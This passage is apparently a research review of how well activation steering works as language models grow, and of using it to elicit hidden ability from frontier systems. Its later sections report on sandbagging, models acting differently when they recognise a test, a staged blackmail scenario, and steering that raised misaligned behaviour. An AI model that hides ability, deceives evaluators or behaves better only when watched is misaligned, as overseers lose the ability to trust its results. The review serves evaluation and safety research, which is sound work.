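A large model can look resistant to steering because its vector is poor. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found that vectors computed from 5 to 30 examples in Llama 2 7B Chat varied widely depending on which examples were drawn. With 200 to 500 examples, repeated draws gave almost the same vector. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) found that using more examples also allowed stronger steering of Llama 3.1 8B before quality collapsed. A study that used too few examples would therefore underestimate the usable range of steering strengths.

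Braun found that the difference vectors of individual pairs also have to agree in direction. The average of two difference vectors of length 1 has length 1 if they point the same way, 0.71 if they are at right angles, and 0 if they point in opposite directions. Poor agreement therefore gives a less accurate direction and, at the same α, a smaller change to the activations.

Bas and Novak seem to contradict this, because across 50 behaviours they found no correlation (−0.045) between the separation of positive and negative examples and the steered model's score for the behaviour. But they measured only the gap between the averages, which can be large even when the examples are widely scattered. The better predictors, such as the signal-to-noise ratio that Bhattarai and Alhanai used, also depend on the scatter.

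Even if every model gets the same examples, a comparison could favour the model whose training data most resembles them. *Genesis Steering* (2026) selected examples that were probably in the training data of Tülu 3 8B. Vectors from these examples steered that model better than vectors from random subsets of the same size. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same base model but different post-training, vectors from the same examples steered worse than those from random subsets.

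#### Inputs that move the wrong way

Steering can have a good average effect and still fail on many questions. Across 36 datasets, Braun and colleagues found that steering moved the model away from the target behaviour on about a third of the test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. An average change of +1 could mean a change of +1 on every question, or +2 on two thirds of them and −1 on the rest. Two models with the same average could differ greatly in reliability, so a comparison should also report the share of questions on which steering had the opposite effect.

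Some of the variation comes from how the answers are labelled. Tan and colleagues balanced the letters A and B when they computed their vectors, but the models were still easier to steer towards one letter than the other. The easier letter was B for corrigibility and A for a dataset about self-awareness. If this bias differs between models, it could create a size trend unrelated to the behaviour being steered.

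### Ceilings, answer formats and chance

Probabilities near 0% or 100% are hard to change. If steering adds 1 to the difference between the raw scores of two answers, a model that gave the target answer a 50% probability rises to 73%, but a model that gave it 90% rises only to 96%. Ali and colleagues measured refusal as a probability, so a higher starting rate in the larger Llama 2 models could explain part of the decline they found. Tan and colleagues' steerability measure avoids this problem because it uses differences in raw scores, although these may typically be larger in a more confident model.

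A ceiling can also keep a strong model out of an experiment. *VERS* (2026) ran one training stage on a 1.7B model but not on an 8B one. The stage needed hard questions that the model got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and the 8B model solved about 96% of the training questions, which left too few suitable ones. The tool-choice test had a similar ceiling.

The effect of steering can also depend on the answer format. Raj chose steering settings on two-option questions and then had a language model grade free-form answers from 0 to 4. For sycophancy, the settings also worked on free-form answers, where the score was 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 with none and 2.77 with positive steering. For hallucination, the score rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 with either negative or positive steering. A size trend measured on two-option questions may therefore not hold for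 free-form answers.

Many comparisons are also too small to detect a moderate difference. Suppose steering changes whether the answer is correct on 10% of the questions in a 500-question test. The standard error of each model's gain is then about 1.4 points, and the difference between two models' gains has a margin of error of about 4 points. The nearly equal gains that Chen and colleagues measured at three sizes with random sampling could easily hide a real trend.

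### Models that differ in more than size

Most studies compare whichever models are available, so size changes together with the model's family, training data and post-training. Wu and colleagues tested 17 models, and five families had models on both sides of a large gap in size. The table gives the rise in the log probability of target words relative to control words:

| Family | Smaller model | Effect | Larger model | Effect |
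|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 9B | 21.0 | 27B | 22.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 11.0 | 70B | 4.5 |
| Mistral | 8B | 7.0 | 24B | 5.5 |
| Phi | 3.8B | 29.4 | 14B | 17.8 |
| Qwen3 | 14B | 13.1 | 32B | 4.9 |

In four of the five families, the larger model responded less to steering, but this may not be because of its size. The researchers tried 15 combinations of layer and strength in models up to 14B and only 6 in larger models. The two Phi models had the same search, but the smaller one is instruction-tuned and the larger one is a base model.

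The shorter search may not explain the whole drop, because it included a layer 80% of the way through the network, where all the smaller Qwen3 models responded best. The Llama and Qwen3 results are worth repeating with the full search. So far, model family seems to matter at least as much as size, since Gemma 2 27B responded five times as strongly as Llama 3.1 70B.

Even within a family, models of different sizes come from separate training runs that may differ in data and method. Base and instruction-tuned models are also hard to compare because they usually receive different prompts. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), which is better designed than most, compares Llama 2 7B with the 7B and 13B chat models and searches for a layer and strength in each. But it gives the base model a plain template and the chat models their official one, so any difference between the base and chat models could come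 from the prompt.

### Predicting which attempts will work

In recent studies, properties of the concept and the vector are much better predictors of whether steering succeeds than model size is. This suggests that size does not have a strong effect on steering.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* uses a score for how cleanly a model represents a concept. Across five models, the best-layer score correlated with the effect of steering at 0.86 to 0.91. A concept's score in Qwen2.5 1.5B also predicted how well steering worked in Llama 3.1 8B, with a correlation of 0.85. Concepts that are easy to steer in one model therefore tend to be easy to steer in a model several times larger. Tan and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B Chat with Qwen 1.5 14B Chat and similarly found that the dataset mattered more than the model.

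Model size was a weaker predictor of the effect of steering. The average effect in the Pythia models rose unevenly with size. It was 3.8 points at 410M, 2.2 at 1B and 3.7 at 6.9B, so the second-smallest model did about as well as the largest. The number of steerable concepts rose more steadily, but Billa counted a concept as steerable if its score passed a threshold, whether or not steering had worked on it.

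Khan and colleagues tried to predict the strength a direction would need from its position among the autoencoder's other directions. Directions with more close neighbours tended to need less strength. At layer 20, the correlation was −0.29 in Gemma 2 2B and −0.55 in the 9B model, and the researchers suggest that larger models have more orderly directions. But at layer 22 of the 2B model the correlation was −0.51, so the choice of layer may again explain much of the apparent difference between sizes.

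Fan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the outcome of each attempt from how steering had changed the activations at the first few tokens of the answer (at most six). It scored about 0.8 on familiar concepts and 0.7 on new ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and the three outcomes count equally. When they used it to choose which strengths to try, they found about 98% of the successes of an exhaustive search while generating 11% as much text. This could make a thorough search practical in large models. But their three models are close in size and come from different families, so they couldn't test size as a predictor.

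None of these studies reports whether a checkpoint's stage of training predicts anything.

### The price in lost ability

A model that changes its behaviour easily but forgets its arithmetic isn't usefully steerable. Raj therefore looked for the largest change in behaviour that keeps the loss of ability within a set budget. Four models, seven behaviours and two directions make 56 cases. In each case Raj first chose the layer with the strongest effect on behaviour. Then Raj chose the strength with the largest effect for which the estimated loss on MMLU and two other benchmarks stayed within 1, 3 or 5 points, even at the pessimistic end of the confidence interval. Finally, Raj tested the chosen settings on new questions:

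| Allowed loss | Cases with a usable strength, out of 56 | Cases that also passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 |

The effect on behaviour nearly always held up, and most of the failures were in ability. Scores fell more on benchmarks outside the budget. At the 3-point settings, the average GSM8K score fell by about 10 points, but each case had only 64 questions, so the drop was clear in just 14 of the 56 cases.

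Raj also compared each vector with random ones. The real vectors raised the probability of the target behaviour by 12.4 points on average. The average gain was close to zero both for random vectors of the same length and for random vectors scaled to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount as the real ones. Matching the disturbance in this way could also make a comparison between two models fair, because it is based on a vector's effect on the output instead of its length.

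All four of Raj's models have 7B or 8B parameters, so these curves can't show a size trend. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) applies eleven measures of side effects to the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. At both sizes, stronger effects generally came with more damage, and no form of activation steering beat a prompt overall. But the researchers steered both models at layer 20, which had made the larger one look easier to steer in the refusal experiment. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) reports severe losses of ability, but its researchers don't determine whether lower strengths would have avoided them, and they call for full curves. Until such curves exist for several sizes of one family, a large model's loss at a single strength is weak evidence of the best trade-off it could have had.

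### An experiment that would separate the views

A decisive experiment would use one model family at several sizes, with every checkpoint from base to RL-trained at each size. Two existing families come close. Qwen2.5 has base and instruction-tuned versions at 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B and 32B, and Open-Reasoner-Zero supplies an RL-trained version of each base model. However, these RL-trained models skip instruction tuning, so they are not a later stage of the instruction-tuned versions. Olmo 3 has checkpoints from successive training stages, but at only two sizes.

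The researchers would compute vectors from the same few hundred pairs in every model, then repeat this with a second set of pairs in case the first suits one checkpoint better. They would also train vectors for each model on the same problems, with the same rewards and number of tuning attempts. In every model, they would test equally spaced relative depths, the same range of relative strengths, and steering at one layer and at many. They would then choose the setting with the largest effect that kept the loss of coherence and ability within a fixed limit.

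Two controls, random vectors and a prompt, would go through the same process. The researchers would run the full search over layers and strengths for the random vectors, because a search can find a setting where a useless vector seems to help by chance. They would revise the prompt as many times as they run trials of the vectors. They would score everything on questions they had not used before, with a scoring program that ignores answer format. If steering changes 10% of answers, they would need about 2,000 questions to measure the difference between two models' gains to within 2 percentage points.

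They would also need to measure unused ability without steering, for example by how much majority voting raises each unsteered model's score. The three views then make different predictions:

| View | From small to large at the same training stage | From base to post-trained at the same size |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models are harder to steer | Best effect and usable range shrink | No definite prediction |
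| Larger models steer as well or better | Best effect and usable range hold steady or grow | No definite prediction |
| Gains depend on unused ability | Gains follow unused ability, and size adds nothing further | Gains shrink as post-training uses up the ability |

Comparing computed vectors with trained ones would help explain any decline in steering's effect with model size. If only the computed vectors had less effect in larger models, the averaging method used to compute them would probably be at fault, because the larger models would still respond to a well-chosen vector. If both kinds had less effect at every layer and strength, resistance to steering in the network itself would be the better explanation.

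## What the record predicts for eliciting ability from frontier systems

To find out the most a frontier system can do, an evaluator might add a steering vector and see whether the system's test score rises. Until someone runs this experiment, any prediction of the result is an extrapolation from findings on much smaller models.

### How far the tested models are from the frontier

*Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) surveys steering papers from before September 2024. Most of the models in those papers had 3 to 10 billion weights. Of the 229 experiments, 164 used models that had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common part of post-training. Two of the papers found larger effects in base models than in instruction-tuned ones, and two found no clear relationship.

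Frontier systems are much larger and have gone through a great deal of reinforcement learning. People also use them as agents, which work through long tasks with tools instead of answering one question. The largest models with published steering results include these:

| Model | Weights | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 65B | 65 billion | Truthfulness of written answers |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | Return to the topic after off-topic steering, honesty |
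| Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 | 235 and 671 billion | Competition mathematics, with amplified experts instead of an added vector |
| GLM-5 | Several hundred billion | Blackmail in a staged scenario |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview | Not published | Emotions, awareness of being tested, misaligned behaviour |

Most of these experiments were attempts to change a behaviour. The clearest attempt to raise a reasoning score used Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, and its gains mostly disappeared when the models sampled their answers. The evidence on how added vectors affect reasoning scores covers only models up to about 32B parameters.

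Many frontier systems, such as DeepSeek-R1, are mixture-of-experts models. Adding a vector can change both which experts process a token and the input those experts receive, so steering may be less predictable in these models. Most comparisons across model sizes used dense models, which use every weight to process every token. All five models that Desai and colleagues tested, up to 70B, were dense.

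### Steering against prompting as models grow

Prompting is the obvious alternative to steering because it needs no access to the weights and takes little effort to try. *AxBench* (2025) introduced a benchmark that compares the two and concluded that steering was "far behind" both simple prompting and fine-tuning.

The model receives an ordinary instruction and has to work a given concept, such as terms related to apple trees, into its answer. Another model grades the answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expresses the concept (C), follows the instruction (I) and reads fluently (F). The score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

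score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any grade is 0, so is the score. An answer full of apple trees that ignores the question therefore earns nothing.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), a separate team from those behind the Paris and tool-calling studies, ran this test on instruction-tuned Gemma models of four sizes in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*. They trained each vector so that adding it made an answer with the concept more likely than one without it, and removing its direction from the activations did the opposite. Another model wrote the prompts, which were instructions to include the concept.

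| Model | Layer | Prompt | Trained vector | Gap | Vector's score as a share of the prompt's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 0.698 | 0.756 | −0.058 | 108% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 20 | 0.731 | 0.606 | 0.125 | 83% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 | 1.075 | 0.892 | 0.183 | 83% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31 | 1.072 | 0.624 | 0.448 | 58% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22 | 1.486 | 1.230 | 0.256 | 83% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24 | 1.547 | 1.269 | 0.278 | 82% |

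(The prompt's score differs between layers of the same model because each layer has its own list of concepts.)

Both methods score higher in the larger models. Between 9B and 27B, the prompt's lead over the vector, in points, grows by about half, but at each model's better layer the vector still scores 82% or 83% of what the prompt does. A vector beat the prompt only in the 2B model, so steering may become somewhat less effective relative to prompting between 2B and 9B.

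Other differences confound the comparison across sizes. The 12B and 27B models come from a newer generation, and the researchers used a different set of concepts for them, let them write 768 tokens instead of 128, and used 168 tuning runs per method instead of 72.

The kind of vector matters much more than model size. At layer 20, vectors computed by averaging scored only 0.178 in the 2B model and 0.322 in the 9B model, or 24% and 30% of the prompt's score. At 27B, the trained vector also beat two trained methods that are more flexible, LoRA (0.982) and a low-rank method that edits activations (0.436), although Wu and colleagues think a longer search might have improved both methods' scores.

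#### Side effects

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes a newer method that imitates a prompt's effect on the activations, and reports higher scores than prompting on this benchmark for both the 2B and 9B Gemma 2 models at layer 20. Combining steering with a prompt also made models follow instructions better than the prompt alone did, though some models became less coherent.

The October 2026 suite in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* casts doubt on how much this matters, because none of its activation methods had a stronger effect than the prompt without also causing more side effects. The results for 50 concepts in Gemma 2 2B show the trade-off, with each grade again running from 0 to 2:

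| Method | Gain in concept grade | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Prompt-imitating steering at all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Vector trained with the method of Wu and colleagues | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Vector computed by averaging | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Steering can make a concept stronger in the answers than prompting does, but the answers then become less relevant to the question. The computed vector did worse than the prompt on all three measures. Model size made little difference to the best method, whose average loss across eleven side effects was 0.11 at 2B parameters and 0.12 at 9B.

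The suite gives all of these side effects equal weight, but an evaluator looking for hidden mathematical ability could tolerate a change in social bias and not a loss of mathematical ability. Some weak steering also improved abilities it wasn't aimed at, and reversing the vector removed or reversed the improvement. The researchers take this as a sign that concepts are entangled inside the model.

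#### Where a prompt may fail

A prompt works only if the model follows it. Wu and colleagues also used prompts and vectors to keep models following a set of rules when the user told them to ignore their instructions. With the rules placed before the user's message, the prompt's score fell from 0.427 in the 12B model to 0.275 in the 27B model, while the vectors' score fell from 0.870 to 0.734. Their explanation is that models that follow instructions better also follow the user's instruction to drop the rules.

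The best reason to steer a frontier system may be to elicit ability it is deliberately withholding. Asking such a system to try harder may achieve nothing, while a steering vector doesn't depend on its cooperation. If the system is not withholding ability, a good prompt will probably bring out most of what a vector could.

### What each view predicts for a benchmark score

If larger models are harder to steer, a frontier system's score should stay flat until the steering is strong enough to damage its answers. A clear gain, at least as large as that of a smaller model in the same family after an equally thorough search, would be evidence against this view. A shift in behaviour alone would be evidence against only the strongest version of the view, that no usable range of steering strengths is left.

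If larger models respond to steering as well as smaller ones or better, the share of errors that steering removes should not fall with size. Chen and colleagues found that steering removed 16% to 28% of errors at 32B. The same share in a system that already scores 90% would add only 1.6 to 2.8 points, which a 500-question test could barely detect. A steady decline in this share across several sizes of one model family, after a full search at each size, would count against this view.

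If the gains from steering depend on how much ability post-training has left unused, they should vary by task. Developers train frontier systems heavily on mathematics and programming, so steering should add little there. It should add more on tasks that training neglected, and most in the base model. A large gain on a task where prompts, repeated attempts and majority voting had revealed no unused ability would count against this view. So would finding that no steering vector helps on a task where a little fine-tuning on other examples helps a lot.

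#### New evidence up to 27B

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (*On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, 2026) provide the broadest recent evidence on trained vectors. They trained one vector per layer in 18 models, from 0.5B to 27B parameters, on 17 tasks including common-sense reasoning, text classification and expert questions. The vectors raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA. The two methods differed by no more than 1.1 points in any model, so there is no sign up to 27B that a fixed vector falls behind a more flexible method as models grow.

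Fourteen of the 18 models were instruction-tuned, so the vectors still added a good deal after ordinary post-training. Some of that gain may come from learning how a task labels its answers, because the researchers trained them on labelled examples. Training all the weights gave only 71.8%, which suggests the settings didn't suit full training. The tasks also provide little evidence about the long reasoning that frontier systems do.

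To see when the ability appears, Gröger and colleagues repeated the training on 15 checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, vectors raised accuracy on text classification from 57% to 86%. Until about 105 billion tokens, the adapted model did no better on science and expert questions than always giving the most common answer. This fits the idea that a vector can use only abilities the model gained in pretraining.

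In another experiment, however, they made up arbitrary rules, such as a letter cipher and a lookup table of words, which no model could have learned in pretraining. The models learned these rules as well with trained vectors as with LoRA. They already had the skill of using a table, but its contents must have come from training the vectors. A trained vector can therefore carry some new information, so a higher score after training doesn't necessarily prove that the model already had the ability.

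### Steering models to be less aware of tests

Developers have steered their own large models mainly to check whether good behaviour in safety tests depends on the model recognising that it is being tested. These experiments show whether steering vectors still work at that scale, but they don't measure gains in ability.

The assessment behind Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* included an early example. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the model became more aware of evaluations during post-training. Steering made it mention them less often, and sometimes made misaligned responses more common. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a later review, gives a second-hand figure of 0% to 8% for the change in misaligned behaviour.

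The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes the method in more detail. Anthropic's researchers computed three concept vectors from matched prompts, such as a pair of situations that differed in whether an agent recognised that someone was testing it. They then steered an early version of the model away from each concept at every layer. As controls, they used vectors from pairs unrelated to safety, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

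The model mentioned tests less often, and its misaligned behaviour increased moderately. The largest change was in its willingness to help with harmful requests. Deception rose only slightly, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Some of the effects were no clearer than those of the control vectors. Even when steered, this version misbehaved less than unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

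These results are evidence against the usable range of steering strengths vanishing in very large models, but they don't show whether it narrows. Anthropic scaled the vectors so that a strength of 1 matched the average length of the activations in the middle layer, and found that odd outputs became noticeable above about 0.1. Because Anthropic steered at every layer, the vectors add up, so this limit can't be compared directly with the higher relative strengths in single-layer studies. In an 80-layer model, vectors at a strength of 0.1 that all pointed the same way would sum to eight times the average length of a middle-layer activation.

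The UK AI Security Institute's Model Transparency Team repeated Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model, in a scenario where the model could blackmail someone. A summary on gentic.news reports that vectors from neutral sentence pairs also shifted behaviour systematically, some in one direction and some in the other, and that the effect didn't always grow with steering strength. If the summary is right, GLM-5 responds readily to added vectors, but a change in its behaviour is poor evidence that a vector had the effect its name implies. The response also seems to differ between models. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that steering test awareness affected safety behaviour differently across several open-weight reasoning models.

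Anthropic has also considered steering a model that customers use. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card for those models, describes a plan to steer the model in a narrow set of cases, without telling the user, so that it wouldn't help build frontier AI. After strong criticism, the company replaced the plan within 48 hours with a visible switch to an older model. The plan suggests that Anthropic thought steering was practical in a frontier product. But making a model worse at a task is much easier than making it better, since almost any large disturbance will make it worse.

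### Hidden behaviours and hidden abilities

Evaluators worry about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a September 2026 model, reports that the company reviewed 500 transcripts from tests of chemical and biological knowledge and 300 from cybersecurity tests, and found no signs of sandbagging that would have affected the results. Researchers also translated some of the model's activations into text to look for thoughts it hadn't written down, but they didn't steer the model in either case.

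Reviewing transcripts can miss a model that fails in a believable way. Steering could in principle catch it, because a sandbagging model already has the ability but doesn't show it. The task is then to change a behaviour, which steering does better than raising a score.

*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* trained a model to write Python type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) when it thought it was being evaluated but not when it thought it was deployed. Adding a steering vector suppressed the model's awareness of evaluation, and it wrote code as if it were deployed. Steering recovered a hidden behaviour, but type hints take no special ability, so the experiment doesn't show that steering would recover the skill to solve a hard problem.

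To test whether steering can recover hidden ability, researchers need a model whose true score they know. They could record its score on a set of hard problems, train it to fail them unless the prompt contains a password, and then measure how much of the original score steering recovers without the password. Repeating this at several sizes would show whether recovery gets harder as models grow. The result would also depend on how the training hid the ability. If the model still works out the answer and then writes a wrong one, a single vector might undo that last step, but if training disrupted the reasoning itself, there may be no ability left for a vector to recover, much as the backtracking vector had no effect in the base Llama model.

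### From chat to agents

Researchers usually choose a steering strength in short chats, but many of the abilities that matter in a frontier system appear only when it works as an agent. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, measured how well the strengths carry over. Pinto steered six models of 3B to 12B, either to induce a behaviour or to bypass one such as refusal, first in chat and then in an agent setup with instructions, dummy tools and several turns. In each setting, Pinto varied the strength and fitted a curve to find the point of half the full effect:

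| Model | Goal | Strength in chat | Strength as agent | Agent's strength relative to chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Induce | 4.84 | 5.85 | 121% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Bypass | 17.9 | 12.4 | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Bypass | 17.0 | 6.2 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Induce | 33.0 | 20.6 | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Induce | 2,320 | 1,434 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Induce | 17.8 | 17.5 | 99% |

(The units differ between models, so only the percentages are comparable. Pinto excluded two other cases whose curves were unreliable.)

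Three of the models needed clearly less steering as agents. Llama needed more, although that result weakens when the fit excludes the highest steering strengths. Qwen2.5 3B hardly changed. There are too few models, most of them close to 7B, to tell whether size matters.

Results from a single steering strength can be badly misleading. In Llama, the effect on the agent was 7% of the effect in chat at one strength and 111% at another. When Pinto induced the behaviour in OLMo 2 7B, the effect on the agent was almost complete at a strength of 30 and gone at 43, because the output had collapsed. An evaluator who reused a strength from chat could easily steer hard enough to collapse the agent's output and wrongly conclude that the agent can't do the task.

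Even a change in the language of the instructions can make steering's side effects worse. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* tested 13 methods on Gemma 2 2B with instructions in four languages other than English. Most methods introduced the concept about as well as they did in English, but the answers lost more relevance with 11 of the 13.

Pinto measured behaviour, not success at long tasks, where small harms could build up. If steering added a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step, an agent would finish only about 37% of the 100-step tasks it would otherwise complete (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A vector that helps on single questions could therefore lower an agent's score.

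### What a gain or a null result tells an evaluator

If a steered system solves problems that it failed before, its steered score is a lower bound on its ability under those conditions, even if nobody understands why the vector works. The evaluator still has to rule out luck by measuring the gain on new questions. For trained vectors, the cipher experiment shows that the training examples must also not contain information that the test is supposed to measure. If a method runs a stronger model alongside the steered one, as in the attempts to match QwQ-32B, the score measures the two models together.

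A result of no gain is much harder to interpret. The system may have nothing hidden, or the evaluator may have used a poor vector, the wrong layer or an unsuitable strength. How much the result should reassure anyone depends on how likely steering was to reveal a hidden ability if there was one. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the system has such an ability, and s the chance that steering would reveal it. If steering never produces a false gain, the probability after a null result is:

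p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

Suppose p, the prior probability that the model has the ability, is 20%. If s, the chance that the method reveals an ability the model has, is 80%, a null result lowers the probability to about 5%. If s is only 30%, the probability falls to 15%, and if s is 10%, it falls to 18%. If resistance to steering grows with model size, s is lowest for frontier systems, where the stakes are highest, and a null result is very weak evidence that they lack the ability.

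The choice of vector affects the results a great deal. Gröger and colleagues compared vectors on nine behaviours and found that trained ones produced the target behaviour at an average rate of 0.68, compared with 0.17 for the best of three kinds of computed vector. For simple operations on the input, such as copying it or returning its last word, the rates were 0.87 and 0.10. The models could plainly do these things, but a researcher who tried only computed vectors would have missed it most of the time.

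An evaluator with access to the weights can estimate s directly by hiding a known ability in a copy of the system and running the same search on the copy. If the search recovers the planted ability, a null result on the original is some evidence that it has no hidden ability, though an ability that the system hides by itself may be harder to find. If the search misses the planted ability, a null result on the original provides no such evidence, and the evaluator would do better to try fine-tuning.
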